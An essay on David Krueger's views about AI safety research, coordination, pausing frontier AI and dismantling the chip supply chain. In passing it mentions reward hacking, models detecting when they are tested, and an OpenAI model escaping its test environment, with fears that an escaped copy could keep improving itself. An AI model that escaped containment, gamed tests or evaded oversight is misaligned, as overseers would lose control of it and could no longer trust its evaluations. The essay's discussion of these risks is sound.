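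Training researchers takes years, and AI agents have begun to do some of their work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A student who spends a doctorate learning to lower a well-defined score is therefore preparing for work that agents can increasingly do.

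Deciding what to work on has been harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Krueger let his students choose their own problems, so they practised the part of research that AI still does badly. In 2026, that practice is a better argument for his kind of group than the number of people it trains, though the argument would quickly weaken if models became as good at choosing problems.

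The post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives another reason to continue with slow projects. Even a very incomplete research agenda could tell future AI systems what to research, and without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. On this view, a student's unfinished work can matter even if AGI arrives before the thesis is finished. Somebody still has to write the work up clearly enough to hand over, and choose well among agendas when the AI systems can pursue only some of them.

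### Getting at the models

The commenter who asked Krueger about computing power in 2021 was thinking of language research, where many people thought companies had done almost all the important work of the previous three years. Even some safety proposals needed a good language model, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge the answer. A professor in this area might do little useful research and have an effect only through students who left for companies. Krueger suggested partnerships, smaller problems, and work on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how models change as they get larger. Researchers can measure these patterns on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but the method fails if a large model does something new.

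The gap has since widened. Less than a decade before 2025, a university could train a language model on a handful of GPUs. According to the magazine Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger told the magazine that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that work without access to them "feels" less relevant. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

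In 2022, Krueger suspected that big models were awkward to use even inside a company, and that companies preferred large projects, which he assumed their leaders directed. Someone who responded about DeepMind agreed that retraining was very expensive and that group projects were more common than at universities, but said that colleagues had already written tools for the usual tasks and that leaders mostly did not direct the projects. Krueger seems to have underestimated how pleasant it was to work at a company.

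In late 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators a new kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four organisations, none of which is a university, publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements weaken the claim that only employees can study the best models, but they do little for a professor with ten students.

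### Speaking out, and walking out

Krueger expected companies to restrict what their researchers could say, and that prediction has held up well at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side. Companies tightened their rules on publishing from about 2022. Another former employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. People stopped proposing projects that they didn't expect to pass this review, so the restrictions affected research as well as publication. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

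Anthropic in 2026 fits his prediction less well. Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 9 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff publicly endorsed the warning without leaving. One was Evan Hubinger, who had suggested the idea behind the cheese maze and now leads alignment work at Anthropic. Antonin quotes him in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026) as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

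Employees still have ties that professors lack. Coxon gave up equity two months from vesting, and said this left nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's models, he showed his announcement to the communications staff of both organisations before posting it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, said he spoke only for himself. A reader can't tell whether such a check by communications staff changed anything, which is enough to make an insider less convincing to a sceptic.

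A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, under whom Krueger had trained in Montreal, asked other safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies too. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) acknowledged real reasons to stay, especially access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and "people like you".

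Hubinger had already briefly made the case for staying in his response to Coxon. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. If the company will build such a system regardless, the people looking for a plan may be the last ones who should leave. Coxon described the same reasoning less kindly, as colleagues resigning themselves to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

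Which of them is right depends partly on how difficult alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, and that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much too hard for those methods. Krueger doubts that technical work will be enough, so he has less reason than Hubinger to value a job at an AI company. Another argument for staying at a company is that an employee can raise the alarm, but companies can keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee may be able to speak out only once.

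Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Within weeks, METR had staff working inside Anthropic with the right to publish what they found. For somebody with Benton's experience, such a position may be better than either of the jobs Krueger compared in 2021, but there were only six places, and Anthropic still decides what to build next.

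## Why did Krueger put coordination ahead of technical solutions?

An evaluator inside an AI company can warn the public about a dangerous system but can't stop the company from building it. Krueger thought the world would need a way to stop companies, because he did not expect researchers to make the most powerful systems safe enough. He told Trazzi that he was "pretty pessimistic about the technical approaches" and did not think anyone could solve alignment. He thought people could do "better and better" at alignment but doubted they would reach the very high standard needed for survival.

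Krueger argued that coordination was needed, meaning agreement among companies, states or researchers not to build or deploy certain systems. He thought that even with better research, companies would still face tradeoffs between safety and performance when they build and release AI. People would therefore need to be able to agree to give up some lines of development and hold back some finished systems, which would take wide support in universities and beyond.

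The standard is high because a system able to kill everyone must never do it, in any of its copies, for as long as people use it. A chatbot, by contrast, can still be a good product if it makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand conversations. Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are evidence that existing training methods fall short of this standard, but they can't show that every future method will too. Krueger's pessimism about future methods is a judgement, and he has since put it more cautiously. In his 2026 essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he wrote that he believed "alignment is not doomed". In Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an interview from the same year, he said that the open problems might take decades, or might be effectively unsolvable for the kind of systems companies now build. The case for coordination still holds, because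 if nobody knows how long the research will take, people need some way to wait for it.

### Choices that research doesn't remove

Krueger told Trazzi that he thought most of the risk came from trade-offs in development and deployment, whereas many people worried that companies would spend too little on safety research. He said no amount of research would make these trade-offs "just go away". Suppose a company needs six months to check a new model properly, and research cuts this to three. A rival that skips the check still releases its model three months earlier. The company may also use the time it saved to build a more powerful model that is harder to check.

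Krueger explained the mechanism more fully in a short talk in December 2023, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. His main example was keeping a person in the loop to review what an AI system proposes before it is carried out. The system might need milliseconds for a step, whereas an organisation takes weeks to discuss the results and decide what to do. Two weeks is about 1.2 billion milliseconds, but that ratio exaggerates how much a company would gain by removing the person, because research also involves experiments that take hours or days however fast anyone thinks. If an experiment takes two days and the discussion takes twelve, dropping the discussion makes the work seven times as fast. Even then, few companies could keep the discussion if their competitors dropped it.

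The best objection is that the trade-offs may be small. In an online exchange about the same claim, one alignment researcher accepted that a safe system would need extra resources, but asked why anyone should expect 1,000% more and not 0.1%. The researcher thought the theoretical question was whether this overhead stays at the same percentage as systems grow (linear) or becomes a smaller percentage (sublinear). For example, if the overhead is the square root of the basic requirement, a system that needs 100 units of resources needs 10 more, or 10%, while one that needs 10,000 needs 100 more, or 1%. The researcher guessed that the overhead was sublinear, though several obstacles to the researcher's own approach could still make that guess wrong. Another participant expected safe systems to need more resources because a system that has to respect complicated human values is harder to design,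 maintain and secure.

Some people go further and argue that alignment benefits developers overall, because a model that does what its users want is a better product. Krueger replied that many of the trade-offs concern assurance, which means knowing that a system is safe. Making a model more helpful doesn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether anyone should trust it. He also disliked the usual name for these trade-offs, "alignment tax", because it suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. His point about assurance establishes that some trade-off will remain, but nobody has measured how large it is for a system that could take over the world, so his expectation that it will be large is again a judgement.

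He also thought that progress on alignment could create danger, in what he called the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, but its developers still don't know how it works or whether they can trust it. It would become safe only with much more progress. For example, companies used reward modelling, which Krueger's group studied, to turn language models that were awkward to use into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted. Good safety research can therefore bring a risky product to market sooner. The width of the ditch depends on how much harder it is to make a system trustworthy than to make it useful.

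### A billion dollars for a one-in-a-million risk

A company might still hold back if it had to bear all the harm from a catastrophe, but existential safety is a common good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. Krueger illustrated this with a system that earns its owner $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about 8 billion people alive, deploying it once would cause 8,000 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, the expected harm is $80 billion, or eighty times the profit. But an owner who considers only their own life would value the expected harm at $10.

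The risks also accumulate. If people deploy *n* such systems and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everybody is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

This is about 0.1% for a thousand systems and 63% for a million. Krueger said he would like to think he wouldn't deploy such a system himself, but that if systems like it exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly."

That goes further than his numbers support. A million systems earning $1 billion each would bring in $1 quadrillion, roughly eight times what the world economy produces in a year. But if the risk per system were one in a thousand, a thousand systems would be enough to reach the same 63%. That figure also assumes that the systems fail independently. If they all share a design, they may all be safe or all fail together, and the total risk could stay close to that of a single system. The incentive is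 the best-supported part of the example, because it works the same way as the incentive to pollute. How quickly it would lead to disaster depends on the risk per system, which nobody knows how to measure.

Even perfect alignment would leave a further problem. Krueger asked his audience to imagine that everyone woke up a thousand times smarter. Many people would immediately exploit flaws in laws and customs that they can't exploit now. This represents AI systems that obey their users, and the result might resemble anarchy, though Krueger allowed that society might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. He also asked them to imagine that only Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter. This represents AI systems that obey their developer, who would acquire extreme power.

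A pause would give society time to adapt, but some researchers think it would make the eventual change more sudden. Factories would keep making chips, and developers could use them all at once when the pause ended. AI would then improve in a jump, and people would lose the chance to study each system before the next one arrived. Krueger answered that a much larger jump is coming anyway, when somebody takes people out of the loop. This weakens the case for continuing without a pause, since progress may not stay gradual. But stored chips could still do harm, because a pause that left the factories running could end in both jumps at once. His later proposals address the objection more directly by stopping the chips from accumulating.

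### From a statement to a campaign

Krueger's comparison with climate change suggests that persuading academics won't be enough. In the 2023 talk he said that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years, and asked his audience to "look at where we are". AI safety did not even have a scientific consensus. He thought people might have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing for that. Since the interview, his focus has shifted steadily from researchers to governments and then to the public.

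In 2023 Krueger initiated the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published. It is a single sentence that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that priority to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies and, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The statement made it much easier to discuss extinction in public without sounding eccentric. But it doesn't include a remedy, so someone could sign it and keep building the systems that pose the risk.

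Krueger had hoped for a stronger reaction from governments. Later that year he joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a research director. He left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila that the job had stopped him from continuing his public outreach, and that the institute's technical research and safety testing did not seem adequate to the risk. He thinks such testing is immature and gives false assurance, partly because models can detect when someone is testing them. His former colleagues hoped this kind of work would tell governments when to intervene, but if he is right, governments that wait for a model to fail a test may wait too long.

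Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024 and rejoined Mila, where he had trained. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists education, outreach, governance and advocacy alongside technical research as ways he tries to reduce the risk of extinction.

In 2025 Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper led by Jan Kulveit. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their future without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to do the work and make the decisions. Once AI does both better, an organisation that keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Krueger gave Mattila the example of shareholders suing a company for letting people make business decisions. Human shareholders might get rich by letting AI decide everything, but then AI would also decide how to spend the money. Krueger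 thought the economy could end up full of successful companies with no people left alive.

Mattila doubted that the process would reach everyone, because people are good at resisting technology even when it would help them, and weak countries have kept their sovereignty despite an overwhelming economic disadvantage. Mattila added that earlier technological revolutions produced extraordinary prosperity, which democracies could share out. Krueger answered that whoever doesn't use AI will become weaker and easier to exploit, and that many weak countries are less sovereign than they look. He conceded that things don't have to end badly, although he thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current course. The competitive pressure he describes is already visible in ordinary business, but the rest of his argument is a forecast that AI will outperform people at nearly every decision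 and that voters won't manage to protect a human role in time.

If the forecast is right, coordination matters even more than Krueger suggested in his interview with Trazzi. Competition among AI owners would cause harm even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted and each owner acted sensibly given what the others were doing, so no alignment technique would fix the problem.

Krueger founded the nonprofit Evitable in 2025 and announced that November that it was hiring. Its stated core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice", and it aims to inform and organise the public through media appearances and partnerships with other civic groups. During his 2026 leave from the university, Krueger wrote that he was working full-time on Evitable. In April he published a blog post every day and appeared in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders.

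That summer, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, Krueger demanded that the company show that no copy was running elsewhere. When people replied that a running copy was unlikely, he answered that OpenAI had to rule it out with very high confidence. He was worried partly because an escaped copy could make a pause impossible, since an agreement among governments wouldn't stop it from improving itself. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026).

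### Removing the chips

Krueger now wants a much more specific agreement than anything in the Trazzi excerpts. In *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) quotes his call for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Krueger welcomed this but thought the plans did not go far or fast enough.

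Krueger must show that a moratorium wouldn't create an authoritarian state. Mattila argued that enforcement would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and that anyone proposing such powers must first argue convincingly that catastrophe is plausible. Other critics fear that leaders could use emergency controls to entrench themselves, especially where democracy is already weakening. Krueger shares part of this worry. He told Mattila that a law keeping people in charge of AI decisions would require "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because people can run AI software on their own computers.

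His answer is to control hardware instead of what people do with it. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, he describes realising in 2023 that governments did not have to choose between spying on everyone and letting anyone build anything, because they could get rid of the advanced chips and the factories that make them. Inspecting a small number of factories and enormous data centres is far less intrusive than watching every computer. But personal computers would keep the models already on them, and researchers might find ways to build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, so his solution may only postpone the choice about surveillance.

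*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* explains why he prefers stopping AI to setting international safety rules. If companies keep making chips, inspectors have to account for every shipment, and a missing one could cause a crisis between the United States and China. The two countries would also have to agree on which uses are safe, though no test reliably identifies a system that will turn on its developers. A country that already has chips and models could break the agreement and become a threat within months, or even days if it only had to adapt an existing model. If it first had to rebuild the whole supply chain, other countries would probably have years to negotiate.

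Krueger set political difficulty aside in this comparison, so "easier" means easier to enforce once governments have agreed. A reader objected that a ban would drive development into secret programmes, whereas safety rules would leave it with visible companies that have a reason to make their systems safer. The reader wanted mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. That would be attractive if somebody could write a convincing safety case for a very powerful system. The reader accepted that tests alone can't provide one, and suggested that companies might spend half their resources on the problem. Steven Koonin of Stanford's Hoover Institution is more sceptical about controlling development at all. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home, but that structural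 constraints weaken the usual tools for regulating development at the global frontier.

Krueger's latest proposal would let people keep using AI. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), he described a "hardwired" pause he had worked out with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models, so a thief or smuggler could not use them to train a better model. The team estimated that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. If there were 20 million, the remaining 0.1% would be 20,000, about a fifth of the number used to train a leading model in 2025. A country that secretly held all 20,000 could still train such a model, but it would take five times as long.

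The plan also conflicts with a warning Krueger gave earlier in the year. He wrote that allowing existing models while banning further training might not go far enough, because AI can drive progress without training, for example by developing better tools for itself. Inference-only chips would prevent anyone from training a successor, but an approved model running on them could still do research. The pause would therefore be safest if governments approved only models too weak to do much of that research, but companies and their customers would least want to be left with those models.

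Politics may be the larger obstacle. Krueger argued in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* that once people are upset enough to demand any serious control of AI, they will soon regard getting rid of the chips as moderate. They worry about their jobs and surveillance, and "stop" is easier to understand and trust than a technical scheme. One commenter thought leaders would gamble on AI anyway because they see it as their only chance to restore their countries' fortunes. Another, who had just met with congressional offices, was more hopeful and thought most politicians don't want the risk either but need to know that voters will support them if they speak out.

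Evitable had planned to make the November 2026 US midterms a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue. Afterwards, Krueger wrote that voters wanted a pause on AI itself, and reported that 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres had gone against the industry. Those votes are weak evidence for his claim, because someone can oppose a data centre over electricity bills and still want better AI. The opinion polls he cites are better evidence, because their questions are more directly about a pause. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.
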